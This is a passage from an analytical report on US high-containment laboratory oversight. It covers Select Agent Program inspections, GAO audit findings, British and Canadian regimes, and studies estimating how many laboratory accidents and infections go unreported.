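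The records therefore support the first explanation only for faults that leave a trace. Inspectors find many of those, and entities generally correct them. The records are weak evidence of everyday conduct in the laboratory. The small number of sanctions adds little, because the program reserves suspension and revocation for extreme cases. The CDC also worried that entities reporting no accidents for years might be failing to report them, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, questioned whether inspections concentrated on the riskiest work.

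### What the public cannot see

The program sends each inspection report to the inspected entity through a secure online system and publishes only totals. Outsiders can learn that inspectors found 28 serious departures in 2023, but not which laboratories had them or what went wrong. The 2002 bioterrorism law behind the program lets agencies withhold the parts of an inspection report that identify an entity or its agents, if they decide that disclosure would endanger public health or safety.

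Freedom-of-information requests have revealed a little more. The Verge Today describes a letter, cited by USA Today in 2016, about the CDC laboratory suspended in 2007. The laboratory had made errors in transferring pathogens, and the program did not reinstate it until 2010. Much of the letter was blacked out. The CDC said the suspension related to one lead scientist and to research on Japanese encephalitis virus, which was no longer a select agent by then. USA Today had also reported that the program had referred more than 100 laboratories for enforcement.

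The Fast Track Action Committee (FTAC, 2015), a federal committee set up to review the rules, recommended that federal laboratories be as open as feasible about the agents they use and the incidents they have. Disclosing these would not reveal what inspectors had found. To estimate how much inspectors miss, as Feinstein did for nuclear plants, a researcher needs to know which inspector visited which site and what each inspector recorded. The program has this information and could release it with the names of inspectors and entities replaced by codes.

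## What auditors found when they examined the inspectors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has examined Select Agent Program records that the public can't see. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) broadly reviews how the program works. Over 15 months, the auditors went through inspection data, enforcement records and the agencies' internal reviews. They interviewed inspectors and people from 18 registered laboratories, and held a two-day meeting with 18 experts in fields such as biosafety, nuclear safety and aviation.

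The auditors compared the program with five things GAO expects of anyone who regulates rare but severe accidents: independence, the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, transparency and the authority to enforce. The program fell short on all five. This was a qualitative judgement, and the 18 laboratories were not a representative sample. The review is good evidence of how the program was organised and where it broke its own rules, but it contains no estimate of how many violations inspectors miss.

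### Inspectors who work for the agencies they inspect

The Department of Agriculture runs its half of the program through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). Both APHIS and the CDC have their own high-containment laboratories, so some inspectors work for the same agency as the scientists they inspect. Many of GAO's experts doubted that such inspectors could be fully independent.

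The agencies had already partly separated their inspectors from their laboratories. In 2003, after criticism from GAO and the health department's inspector general, the CDC moved its inspectors into an office that had no registered laboratories. Starting in 2013, APHIS changed its reporting lines because its inspectors had reported to a director whose division included laboratories they inspected.

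The main safeguard was to keep each agency from leading inspections of its own laboratories. Under a 2012 agreement, APHIS provides the lead inspector whenever the program visits a laboratory that the CDC owns. In March 2015 the agencies agreed that the CDC would lead at every laboratory the Department of Agriculture owns. GAO found that APHIS still led at least three of those inspections before the end of the year. One was at an APHIS laboratory, one was at a laboratory of its sister agency, the Agricultural Research Service, and one was at a laboratory where scientists from both agencies worked together. APHIS officials said they had overlooked the new rule, and the program had no process for checking that anyone followed it.

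The agreement separated the agencies only partly, even when they followed it. CDC inspectors still helped inspect CDC laboratories because they knew more about human pathogens. Some APHIS inspectors told GAO that they sometimes relied on CDC colleagues to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Program officials saw advantages in being inside the two agencies. Inspectors can ask agency scientists about an unfamiliar technique, and CDC inspectors can quickly switch to emergency work, as they did in 2015 after the discovery that an army laboratory had been shipping live anthrax. GAO didn't show that inspectors were more lenient with their own agency. That would require comparing what CDC and APHIS inspectors record at their own agency's laboratories with what they record at similar laboratories elsewhere.

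In December 2017 the program adopted a written procedure for the swap, and the two directors now check the assignments at meetings every two weeks. The procedure is narrower than the 2015 rule because the CDC has to lead only at laboratories that APHIS owns, so the visit to the sister agency's laboratory would not violate it. An outside review in 2019 made eight further recommendations on independence. A senior official told GAO that an independent board would regularly assess the risks of the structure.

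The inspectors still belong to the two agencies. Congress went further with nuclear power in 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated the industry, and Congress moved regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Where inspectors spend their time

GAO found that the program had never formally assessed which laboratory activities were the most dangerous. The program's policy was to make at least one verification visit to every entity between renewals, which came every three years, regardless of the entity's record. It also scored entities by risk and could visit some more often, but the inspector general had suggested that the CDC could improve its scoring, for example by considering whether a laboratory had previously reported losses or releases.

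Many of the experts and laboratory staff thought that inspectors spent too long on inventories, counting vials and comparing them with the records. The experts pointed out that a thief could take a little material from a vial, leaving the count unchanged, and grow more elsewhere. Some staff also complained about record reviews in which every "Rob" had to match a registered "Robert". No laboratory had reported a theft since reporting became mandatory in 2003, whereas the best-known recent accidents came from unsafe procedures. But if counting vials can't detect this kind of theft, the lack of reports is weak evidence that none occurred.

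APHIS officials replied that the program's mandate was security, since Congress had created it in response to terrorism. They also said it was much easier to check that a door has a lock than that people carry out laboratory procedures safely. The program did not test whether those procedures worked, because it considered such testing the laboratory's job. These answers support the suspicion, raised by the remote inspections of 2020, that inspectors mostly record what is easy to verify.

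The CDC's 2015 internal review had already recommended that the two agencies analyse their inspection data to learn which findings were associated with higher risk. Two years later they hadn't done so. Officials told GAO that they lacked the tools and were waiting for a new database.

By September 2020 the program was using two scores to schedule inspections. The registration score reflects factors such as an entity's size and the agents it holds. The compliance score reflects past problems such as suspensions and severe inspection findings. GAO accepted this as a response to its recommendation, although it had asked the program to identify the riskiest *activities* and the scores rank whole entities. A high score may bring a laboratory more visits without changing what inspectors do when they get there. The compliance score also depends on what earlier inspectors found, so a laboratory whose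 faults they missed looks safer than it is and may get less attention. The program could find out how often this happens by also inspecting some entities chosen at random.

### Too few inspectors

In August 2017 the CDC had 51 inspector positions, seven of them vacant, for about 238 entities. APHIS had 11 positions, up from seven in 2015, for about 38 entities. That is only a handful of entities per inspector, but a large site could occupy up to ten inspectors for a couple of weeks. Inspectors also wrote the reports, handled requests to change registrations and answered laboratories' questions. APHIS inspectors said they generally spent between half and three-quarters of their time travelling, while the CDC capped travel at 40%.

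The workload caused delays. In 2016 the CDC took between 4 and 224 business days to issue an inspection report, and 27% of its reports missed the 30-day target. Late reports can keep laboratories from correcting safety faults promptly. One laboratory told GAO that it had lost a grant because the program took more than a year to approve a change to its registration. The program was issuing reports faster by 2025, when it averaged 19 business days across the whole program.

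Because of the shortage, APHIS also had a security specialist inspecting ventilation systems, which keep pathogens from escaping into the environment, until it hired a facilities specialist in August 2017.

Most of the laboratory representatives GAO spoke to thought inspectors generally had the right expertise, but the agencies' own reviews, the CDC's in 2015 and APHIS's in 2016, found that inspectors varied in their knowledge of the regulations, their skill and their approach to inspections. Several laboratories told GAO that some inspectors had demanded things the rules didn't require. Feinstein had found similar differences among nuclear and workplace inspectors.

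APHIS and the CDC planned their staffing separately. APHIS had relied on the CDC for much of its training, but the CDC's training strategy did not specifically cover APHIS's needs. GAO asked for a joint workforce plan. In response, the agencies assessed their training needs together and by September 2020 had set up 12 courses for new inspectors and six for experienced ones. They also began using the new database to move staff to where the work was.

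GAO's page for *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) lists all 11 recommendations as closed and implemented. The recommendations cover six changes, five of which GAO recommended to both agencies. Besides the changes to the swap, the scoring and the training, APHIS documented its reporting line, and the program agreed to tell laboratories about common departures and equipment failures. GAO's notes on the closures describe new procedures and courses, in several cases based on the program's own account, but give no figures on whether inspectors now find more.

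### Counting pathogens that should have been dead

Scientists often kill, or inactivate, a pathogen before sending it to colleagues, who can then study it with fewer precautions. If inactivation fails, the recipients may handle a live pathogen believing it is dead. For GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (August 2016), auditors tried to find out how often inactivation had failed from 2003 through 2015.

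GAO could not determine the total number of failed inactivations. A key reason was that the program's reporting forms didn't require laboratories to identify an incident as a failed inactivation, so the program could not easily find these cases in its files. The program knew of 10 incidents, and GAO found 11 more.

The program had identified 10 of the 21 known cases, or 48%. People who believe a sample is dead have little reason to test it, so GAO probably missed some cases too, and the true share would then be lower. The figure is not an inspector's detection rate, because the program may have failed to recognise what kind of incident it was even when a laboratory reported it properly.

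GAO also found that laboratories had different ideas of what it meant to validate an inactivation method, that is, to show that it reliably kills the pathogen. Some tested their methods much more rigorously than others, and they had little federal guidance. The program issued common definitions and guidance in early 2017, added "inactivation failure" to its reporting form that November, and approved a procedure for analysing incident reports in 2018. GAO lists this report's recommendations as implemented too. The new form should make reported failures easy to count, but it can't capture failures that nobody notices.

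### Federal laboratories and enforcement

While tracing these incidents, GAO noticed that the program treated similar cases differently. It had referred laboratories to investigators over failed inactivations, but it did not refer two 2014 incidents at laboratories in the CDC's own parent department. The program had no consistent written criteria for referrals.

The 2017 review found that the program suspended or revoked ten registrations from 2003 through 2016, twice as many as USA Today had counted up to May 2016. Only one of the ten belonged to a federal laboratory, but that doesn't by itself prove favouritism. If a fifth of registered entities were federal and the program treated everyone alike, there would still be about a 38% chance that one or none of the ten was federal.

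No federal laboratory had paid a civil fine. The health department's inspector general had decided not to fine them, because the government would only be paying itself and because he thought corrective action plans worked better. The Department of Agriculture said it would consider such fines. The inspector general's reasoning is sensible, but his decision means many federal laboratories face one fewer penalty than a university does for the same violation.

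In June 2017 the CDC and the inspector general agreed on criteria for referrals, and that September the program finalised its guide to the severity of departures. Written criteria make unequal treatment easier to spot, at least for someone who can see the case files.

### Laboratories and risks outside the rules

The Select Agent Program can inspect only laboratories that hold something on its list. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 3,515 level 3 laboratories worldwide, 47% of them, or about 1,650, in the United States. At the end of 2024, 230 entities were registered with the program. One entity can run several laboratories, so these figures don't give an exact share, but they suggest that many level 3 laboratories are outside the program.

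Even the number of level 4 laboratories in the world is uncertain. Garbuglia and colleagues found totals ranging from 43 to 110, and no comprehensive international register.

In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), GAO found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking the growth in these laboratories and the combined risk they posed. It recommended that the government choose one body to determine how many laboratories the country needed and what oversight they should have. Five years later, GAO still found that no federal entity was responsible for strategic planning and oversight, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. Agencies had expanded their laboratories according to their own missions and the money Congress approved.

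Agencies' internal policies were often incomplete. In March 2016, in another report titled *High-Containment Laboratories*, GAO checked the policies of eight departments and 15 of their agencies for six elements, including incident reporting, training and inspections. The policies of five departments and nine agencies lacked at least one element.

A list of agents also leaves out the equipment people use to work on them. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, released in October 2026, examined surplus laboratory equipment. The two departments that run the Select Agent Program had sold 1,316 pieces in four years. Nine were freeze dryers and mass spectrometers subject to export controls, because certain countries could use them to develop biological weapons or gain a military advantage. Federal rules required the departments to report this to the General Services Administration, which manages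 such sales, but they had not. They had concentrated on decontaminating the equipment and had never assessed the risk that a buyer might misuse it.

GAO also tested the sales process. Its staff used fictitious identities, one of them a non-profit organisation, to acquire four pieces of equipment that experts said could pose a biosecurity risk. The exercise proves more clearly than any review of paperwork could that someone could get such equipment under a false name, though it doesn't show how often anyone has. CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to 'severe bioterrorism threat'* lists four recommendations, including regular risk assessments by both departments, and says the agencies generally agreed with them.

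In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk biological research. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces earlier frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on what the research could lead to.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, proposed a broader change the following month. Its current guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all laboratory research with biohazards that may endanger human health: microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, toxins and prions. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all such research, regardless of who funds it. The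 Select Agent Program doesn't cover tuberculosis, but a university laboratory studying it would come under these rules if the university had a single NIH grant.

The draft would still leave gaps. It would not cover private companies without NIH funding or pathogens that endanger only livestock or crops. NIH asked for ideas on how to encourage institutions it doesn't fund to comply voluntarily. Institutions' own biosafety committees would do much of the oversight, which would have some of the weaknesses that the inspector general found in laboratories' self-inspections. NIH took comments until 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after the final version is published.

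### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada started regulating laboratories because of disease outbreaks, whereas the American program grew out of bioterrorism. Britain acted after a smallpox outbreak in 1978. Canada created its public health agency partly because officials couldn't tell during the 2003 SARS outbreak which laboratories were working with samples of the virus. The table gives the main differences as officials described them to GAO in 2017.

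| | United States | Great Britain | Canada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | Units inside the CDC and APHIS | Health and Safety Executive, a separate agency | Public Health Agency of Canada |
| Owns or shares a department with laboratories it regulates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pathogens covered | 66 listed agents and toxins | All that may be hazardous | Thousands, including those handled at level 2 |
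| Level 4 inspections | Yearly, as an aim | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Level 3 inspections | At least two in three years | According to risk | At least one in three years, as an aim |
| Vial counts | A regular part of inspections | Not at every inspection | Not at every inspection |

British inspectors choose which level 3 laboratories to visit based on the pathogens, how people use them and how much harm an accident could cause. They then check a sample of the laboratory's safety measures and whether it could limit the harm from an accident. Canada bases its licences on how dangerous the pathogen is and requires more of research laboratories, which it considers riskier than others. Canadian scientists must submit a plan for managing their risks, and inspectors check that they have taken appropriate steps.

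These regimes cover far more pathogens than the American one, but they don't necessarily involve more inspection. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says it lacks the resources to visit every level 3 laboratory each year, so a laboratory it wrongly rates as low-risk could wait a long time for a visit. Although it is more independent than its American counterparts, it cannot fine or prosecute other government bodies, so British government laboratories escape some penalties just as American ones do.

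GAO's comparison doesn't show whether British or Canadian inspectors catch a larger share of violations, because it rests mainly on officials' descriptions and contains no detection rates. GAO has since compared the biosafety and biosecurity standards of selected G20 members, again using publicly available material. Garbuglia and colleagues report that the Global Biolabs project at King's College London gave Canada 18 out of 20 for biosafety. But the project scored things like laws, training and incident planning, and a country can score well on those while its inspectors miss many violations.

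The best argument for the risk-based approach comes from other industries. A White House committee reported in 2017 that the chemical, nuclear and airline industries had greatly reduced the number and severity of accidents by concentrating on risk. Those industries differ from laboratories in many ways, and better equipment or other changes may account for some of the improvement.

In Canada, the most serious violations can bring up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors can't use what people report about an accident against them in a criminal case unless the report was false or misleading. Canadian officials and laboratory staff told GAO that this protection encourages people to report accidents despite the penalties. It could therefore affect how much the regulator learns between visits.

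## Incident reports and how many incidents they miss

In 2024, laboratories sent the Federal Select Agent Program 273 reports of releases. According to the program, none of the releases made anyone ill or spread outside a laboratory, but that covers only the releases that somebody recognised and reported.

### Release reports in the United States

Laboratories outside the program's register sent 190 of the 273 reports, and registered entities sent the other 83. After the releases, employers gave 945 people health checks or treatment, such as blood tests, symptom monitoring or preventive antibiotics, and 876 of those people were from unregistered laboratories.

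The main reason is that clinical laboratories often handle select agents without knowing it. Suppose a hospital takes blood from a patient with an unexplained fever. A technician grows bacteria from the sample and examines the culture on an open bench, as usual. Two days later a test identifies *Brucella*, which can infect people who inhale it. By then she and several colleagues may have breathed it in, and the hospital has a release to report. A scientist who studies *Brucella* at a registered entity knows what is in the dish and can open it inside a ventilated cabinet.

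In 2024, laboratories sent the program 1,484 reports of select agents in specimens, including 161 human specimens with *Brucella melitensis* and 145 with the bacterium that causes tularemia. Work on an open bench can also expose several people at once. The unregistered laboratories gave care to an average of 4.6 people each, compared with 1.7 at the registered entities that gave any care.

The total of 273 releases therefore mostly reflects how often patients bring select agents into hospitals. The relevant number for the places that the program inspects is 83. The program agreed with the reporting laboratories that 42 of the 273 releases posed little or no risk of exposure. All 42, about half of the 83, seem to have come from registered entities, because the 190 unregistered laboratories all provided care. Registered entities therefore report at least some minor events. Unregistered laboratories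 may file a report only when somebody needs care, in which case their smaller releases are missing from the total.

The number of reported incidents also depends on which pathogens are on the list. Three *Brucella* species were removed from it in January 2025, so the national count should fall even if laboratories are no safer.

### Canada's national reporting system

Canada requires reports on a much wider range of pathogens. Since December 2015, licensed facilities have had to report exposures "without delay" to the Public Health Agency of Canada if the pathogen poses at least a moderate risk to the person handling it. These pathogens include common bacteria such as *Staphylococcus aureus*. The agency follows up on each report and confirms or rules out the exposure.

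The *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada* reports counted 40 confirmed exposure incidents in 2022 (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023), 63 in 2023 (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) and 71 in 2024, the most recent count (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025).

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed exposure incidents | 40 | 63 | 71 |
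| Incidents per 1,000 licences | 38 | 60 | 67.5 |
| People affected | 93 | 85 | 132 |
| Confirmed infections | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspected infections | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Median days from incident to report | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |

The 78% rise in reported incidents over two years doesn't show that Canadian laboratories became more dangerous. Tran and colleagues point out that work returned to normal after the pandemic. The agency had also spent several years teaching laboratories how to report incidents, through webinars, online courses and inspections. The 2024 rate was not significantly higher than the 2016 to 2023 average of 55.5 per 1,000 licences.

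An earlier jump is just as hard to interpret. In *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) found that confirmed exposures rose from 42 in 2017 to 93 in 2018, then fell to 61 in 2019. They could not tell whether laboratories had more accidents in 2018 or simply reported more of them. The count from the invented laboratory, whose new manager persuaded staff to speak up, is ambiguous in the same way.

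The design of the form also affects what laboratories report. In March 2018 the agency added questions with specific examples of human factors, such as departing from a procedure or a manager allowing too little time for a job. Human factors rose from 13% of all the causes that laboratories cited in 2017 to 22% in 2018. Balbontin and colleagues think the new questions helped reporters recognise their own part in an accident, since people probably didn't become much more careless within a year. For years, the American form gave laboratories no way to flag a failed inactivation.

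### Causes and who gets exposed

In 2024, Canadian laboratories cited human factors in 62% of confirmed exposures. They cited problems with written procedures in 38%, equipment in 34% and training in 32%. The laboratories chose the causes themselves and could cite several for one incident, averaging more than two. "Human factors" covers both momentary slips and deliberate corner-cutting, so the 62% doesn't show how often people knowingly broke a rule.

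The descriptions of individual accidents are more informative. In many of them, staff worked with a culture on an open bench before they knew it contained a dangerous pathogen, which also leads to many American release reports. Others involved needles, broken glass and spills. Staff usually wore gloves and laboratory coats, but they were less consistent about masks and eye protection. Three-quarters of the people affected were technicians or technologists, with a median of 8.5 years of laboratory experience, so most of the accidents were not beginners' mistakes.

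Private companies report few incidents for the number of licences they hold. In 2023 they held 51% of the licences but reported only four of the 63 incidents, while universities held about 21% and reported 32. Companies may do less hazardous work, take more care, or leave more incidents unreported. In 2024 their incidents affected an average of four people each, more than in any other sector. This could be because companies report only their larger accidents, but they report so few that one or two large incidents could also explain the average.

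Mandatory reporting also has gaps. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Voluntary Incident Reporting* lists incidents that facilities may report but don't have to, including exposures to blood or urine that hasn't been cultured or processed, and incidents at facilities exempt from licensing. The national count can therefore miss a nurse or technician who is infected directly by a patient's blood sample, even if everyone follows the rules.

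### Checking a laboratory's log against its reports

The Canadian rules provide one way to find unreported incidents. Every licensed facility must keep an internal record of its biosafety and biosecurity incidents. Visiting inspectors compare that record with the reports the facility has sent to the agency. If the record includes a needlestick that the agency has no report of, the inspectors have found a reporting failure.

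At least one on-site inspection uncovered exposures from 2016 to 2023 that the facility had never reported to the agency. The facility then entered them retrospectively, which lengthened the reporting delays in the national figures for 2023. A quarter of that year's confirmed exposures reached the agency more than 16 days after they happened, more than twice the equivalent delay the year before. Nafees and colleagues don't give the number of unreported exposures. But the facility went up to seven years without reporting them, and when inspectors visit only every few years, records can go missing and staff can leave between visits.

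The method can find an incident only if someone wrote it down. It can find an accident that a manager logged but didn't pass on, but not a cut that a technician treated and told nobody about. A facility can also conceal an accident by leaving it out of the log. Because the log and the official reports both depend on someone recording the incident, they are poorly suited to the two-list estimate, which needs independent sources.

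Failing to report an incident is an offence in Canada. The Public Health Agency of Canada can respond with a notice of non-compliance, more frequent inspections or changes to the licence. More frequent inspections make sense for a laboratory that has hidden accidents, but the penalties may make managers more careful about what they let staff write in the log.

All of the Canadian analyses acknowledge possible underreporting, and Tran and colleagues state that its scale "cannot be estimated". It can't be estimated from the reports alone, but researchers elsewhere have tried to do so by asking laboratory workers directly.

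### The Belgian survey

*Laboratory-Acquired Infections in Belgium (2007-2012)* (Willemarck, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, 2015) reports on an anonymous online survey by Belgium's biosafety unit about infections and accidents in those years. The Flemish health agency requested the survey, according to Sciensano, the country's public health institute, and the researchers at first limited it to Flanders. The survey had about 50 questions, according to the unit's website, biosafety.be, with one questionnaire for safety officers and occupational physicians and another for laboratory staff. The staff questionnaire, also on the site, gave a completion time of about 15 minutes and included infections without symptoms in its definition.

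The results suggest that hardly any laboratory infections become public. Belgium had three publicly reported infections before the survey, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022). Respondents described another 74 to 95, so only 3% to 4% of the known infections had been public. Of the unpublicised infections, 19 to 26 involved more dangerous pathogens such as tuberculosis, *Brucella* and rabies, while none of the three public infections did.

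The 3% to 4% counts only infections that appeared in print, so it isn't the reporting rate that matters to a regulator. An infected technician may have told her employer, her doctor and the insurer without anything being published. The survey also relied on volunteers, who had to remember events from up to five years earlier. Because their answers were anonymous, a technician and her safety officer might both have described the same infection without the researchers knowing. And someone who works with *Salmonella*, the most common culprit in the survey, may have caught it from food outside work. On the other hand, the total leaves out any infections among people who didn't take part.

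Even so, the Belgian survey makes the official Canadian figures look low. Canadian laboratories reported 25 confirmed or suspected infections from 2016 to 2022. Relative to population, the Belgian survey found roughly 15 times as many infections per year. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the Belgian survey counted infections without symptoms and the Canadian system leaves out uncultured patient samples. These differences probably don't explain all of it.

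### Comparing workers' accounts with official forms

A study at Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institution, comes closer to measuring a reporting rate, because the researchers searched the institution's accident forms for each accident that workers described. For *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*, Lessa, Succi and da Silva (2025) invited all 134 animal workers at one of its institutes to fill in a questionnaire in 2020. The 53 who did described 29 accidents from 2014 to 2019.

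They found forms for 16 of the 29 accidents, a reporting rate of 55%. The workers thought they had reported 18, so even a frank worker's memory slightly overstates how many reports reached the file. With only 29 accidents, a standard 95% interval for the rate is wide, from about 38% to 72%. An accurate interval would be wider still, because some workers had several accidents and people tend to be consistent in whether they report them.

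The institute's files contained 45 accident forms for those six years. Lessa and colleagues did not calculate a total, but the two-list formula gives about 82 accidents, of which about 24 were on neither list. These estimates are probably too low, because people are more likely both to remember and to report the more serious accidents.

The accidents missing from the official forms were the ones most typical of work with animals. Workers described five scratches and four bites, and the researchers could match none of the scratches and only two of the bites to a form. Falls and cuts that involved no contact with biological material made up 20 of the 45 official forms, probably because they sent people to a doctor for stitches or a dressing. Anyone who planned safety measures from these forms would focus on falls and overlook scratches, which can transmit an infection from an animal.

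Surveys of medical staff give a similar range. *Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya* surveyed 116 staff from 108 health facilities about their accidents in 2014 and 2015. Eighty-nine had experienced at least one, and 56 of them (63%) said they had reported theirs. The survey did not check their answers against records. Only 22% of the staff worked somewhere with a mechanism for reporting exposures, so many of those who reported can only have told a supervisor. Lessa and colleagues cite hospital studies in which health workers in Portugal reported 55% of their accidents and doctors in France reported about 30%.

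### What reaches the scientific literature

Much of what outsiders know about laboratory infections comes from published case reports. By the mid-1970s, the microbiologist Robert Pike had collected 3,921 infections, of which 2,465, or 63%, had been published (reviewers usually give 64%). Pike also got information directly from laboratories. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, he and his colleague Edward Sulkin sent questionnaires to about 5,000 laboratories in 1949 and learned of 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal.

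Pike's 63% is the published share of the infections he knew about, so the share of all infections must be lower. Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell (2018), in *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, add that his cases came mostly from research and animal laboratories and did not represent clinical laboratories. Publishing was also more attractive then, because an infection with a little-known microbe could be a scientific discovery, while few journals today would publish another case of laboratory brucellosis.

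Manheim and Lewis catalogued 71 accidental and deliberate exposures to high-risk pathogens from 1975 to 2016, using government documents, news stories, books and journals, but without a systematic search. They note that three of these events appeared in a review of papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The review covered only American workplaces from 2006 to 2015. About 23 of the catalogued events were within that scope, so the review included only about one in eight of them. Manheim and Lewis compare the three with all 71, which makes the review look less complete than it was.

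The catalogue also shows how much the record depends on who looks for incidents. Of the 71 events, 28 date from 2003 to 2006. Biodefence research was expanding then, but those were also the years for which an activist group, the Sunshine Project, requested accident records from American universities. The Select Agent Program's reports to Congress for the same years omit many of the accidents the group uncovered, as well as several events that became public in other ways. Manheim and Lewis call their catalogue a "generously underestimated lower bound".

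Garbuglia and colleagues report that a review covering 2000 to 2021 found 309 laboratory infections and escapes worldwide, involving 51 pathogens. Eight were fatal, and 69% involved procedural errors. That is about 14 incidents a year worldwide, while the Belgian survey found at least 15 infections a year in Belgium alone. The 309 cases can help explain how accidents happen, but they are nearly useless for estimating how many occur.

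Publication also varies by country. Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell found 27 published reports of laboratory infections from the Asia-Pacific region between 1982 and 2016, although nearly 60% of the world's people live there. Twenty-one of those reports came from rich countries such as Australia, Japan and South Korea. The region may have fewer laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and the search covered only English-language publications. But poorer countries with weaker biosafety are unlikely to have had fewer infections per laboratory than Australia.

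### Quiet laboratories and quiet hotlines

No comparable study exists for American registered entities, but there are some signs of missing reports. The health department's inspector general found that nearly 75% of entities reported no theft, loss or release from 2013 to 2015, and this lack of reports worried the CDC.

Three-quarters of entities reported no releases in three years, far more than a rough calculation would predict. In 2024, 230 registered entities filed 83 release reports, a rate of about 1.1 per entity over three years. If every entity had the same risk and the same willingness to report, about a third would have no releases in that time by chance. The gap could mean that some releases went unreported, but entities also differ enormously. Some store a few vials and rarely open them, while others run dozens of infected-animal experiments a year. The earlier period may also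 have had fewer releases. The program could learn more by comparing entities that report no releases with others that hold similar agents and do a similar amount of work.

Blood tests also show that incidents go unnoticed. Some laboratories routinely test their staff for antibodies, which reveal an infection even in someone who never felt ill. In Manheim and Lewis's catalogue, four of the seven American events from 2012 to 2015 were infections of this kind, with Q fever or *Brucella*, and the laboratories knew about them only because they tested. No confidential hotline or reporting duty could have revealed them, since the workers did not know they had been infected.

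The two inspectors general's confidential lines have added very little, at most five reports a year. Inspectors general mainly deal with fraud, waste and abuse of public money, so a technician worried about a colleague's gloves may not think to call one. The low numbers are therefore poor evidence that people have no concerns.

### Why people don't report

Manheim and Lewis argue that almost everyone involved has a reason not to report an incident. A worker may expect blame even after following every precaution. The laboratory may receive a reprimand or lose funding, and the government that paid for the research may be embarrassed. Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell also mention stigma as a reason. These explanations are plausible, but neither paper measures how often they apply.

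Of the 14 Brazilian workers who explained why they had not reported an accident, eight thought it was too minor. Two didn't want to report, two said there was no procedure for treating that kind of accident, one blamed paperwork and one said such accidents happened too often. A French study that Lessa and colleagues cite also found that people became less inclined to report accidents as they had more of them. In Kenya, sharps injuries were more likely to be reported than other incidents, perhaps because staff knew that a needle can transmit HIV.

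Most of the measured underreporting comes from people deciding that an accident isn't worth reporting. This is dangerous in a laboratory because the severity of an injury is a poor guide to the risk of infection. A scratch from an infected animal can be more serious than a fall that breaks a wrist.

Fear may still be more important than 14 answers suggest, because workers who hide accidents from their employer are unlikely to volunteer for its survey about them, and 81 of the 134 Brazilian workers did not take part. But one small result counts against fear of losing a job as the main explanation. Among workers who had had accidents, 11 of 16 outsourced workers had reported one, compared with eight of 16 permanent employees, although outsourced workers presumably have less job security.

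The remedy depends on why an incident goes unreported. If people think an accident is trivial, training and a short form may be enough, and a regulator can list the minor events it wants reported. People who fear punishment need protection, such as Canada's rule that keeps truthful accident reports out of criminal cases. If nobody notices an exposure, only testing will find it.

### How much gets reported

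The studies measure several things that people loosely call reporting:

| Evidence | What counted as reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lessa and colleagues, Brazil | An official accident form existed | 55% |
| Kenyan laboratory staff | The worker recalled reporting | 63% |
| French hospital doctors, cited by Lessa and colleagues | The doctor reported the accident | about 30% |
| Pike's collection, to the mid-1970s | Someone published the infection | 63% |
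| Belgian survey, 2007–2012 | The infection was publicly known | 3–4% |

Workers report somewhere between 30% and 63% of the accidents they notice and remember. GAO found that the Select Agent Program knew of 10 of 21 failed inactivations (48%), which is in the same range, though for partly different reasons. The share of accidents that becomes public is much less certain and may be only a few percent today.

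If registered entities reported 55% of their releases in 2024, the 83 reports would correspond to about 150 releases. If they reported 30%, there would have been about 280. These estimates leave out exposures that nobody noticed, and they rely on reporting rates for animal workers and hospital doctors. The Belgian rate of 3% to 4% is unsuitable here because it measures how often incidents became public, and the program's reports are mostly confidential. Using it would give more than 2,000 releases.

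None of these rates applies well to level 4 laboratories. Belgium had no such laboratories, and only a quarter of the survey's respondents worked at level 3. The Brazilian workers bred and looked after animals, and the Kenyans worked in ordinary health facilities. Canada has two licences for pathogens in the highest risk group, and its laboratories reported no exposures to them in 2023 or 2024.

A researcher who pricks herself with a needle contaminated with Ebola virus can hardly consider it minor, and her life may depend on prompt treatment, so staff should report obvious exposures much more often than at a rodent facility. A small tear in a suit or a skipped step in the shower is easier to dismiss, and reporting it could stop the whole laboratory's work. Someone would have to survey the staff to learn how often they report either kind of incident, but the United States has only eight entities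 with level 4 laboratories, so a description of an unusual accident could easily identify the person who had it.

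## How serious laboratory failures came to light

Surveys can estimate how many accidents go unreported, but they don't show what inspectors did while a dangerous practice continued. For a few serious failures, investigators later worked out when the dangerous practices took place, so we can compare them with what inspectors recorded at the time.

### Texas A&M's unreported infections

On 9 February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella* bacteria into an airborne mist inside a chamber. She then cleaned the chamber. She was an experienced scientist who normally worked with tuberculosis, which people usually catch by breathing it in, so she wore a respirator and loose-fitting glasses. *Brucella* can also enter through the eyes, and investigators concluded that it infected her that way. Nobody had trained her to work with *Brucella*, and she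 lacked the required approval.

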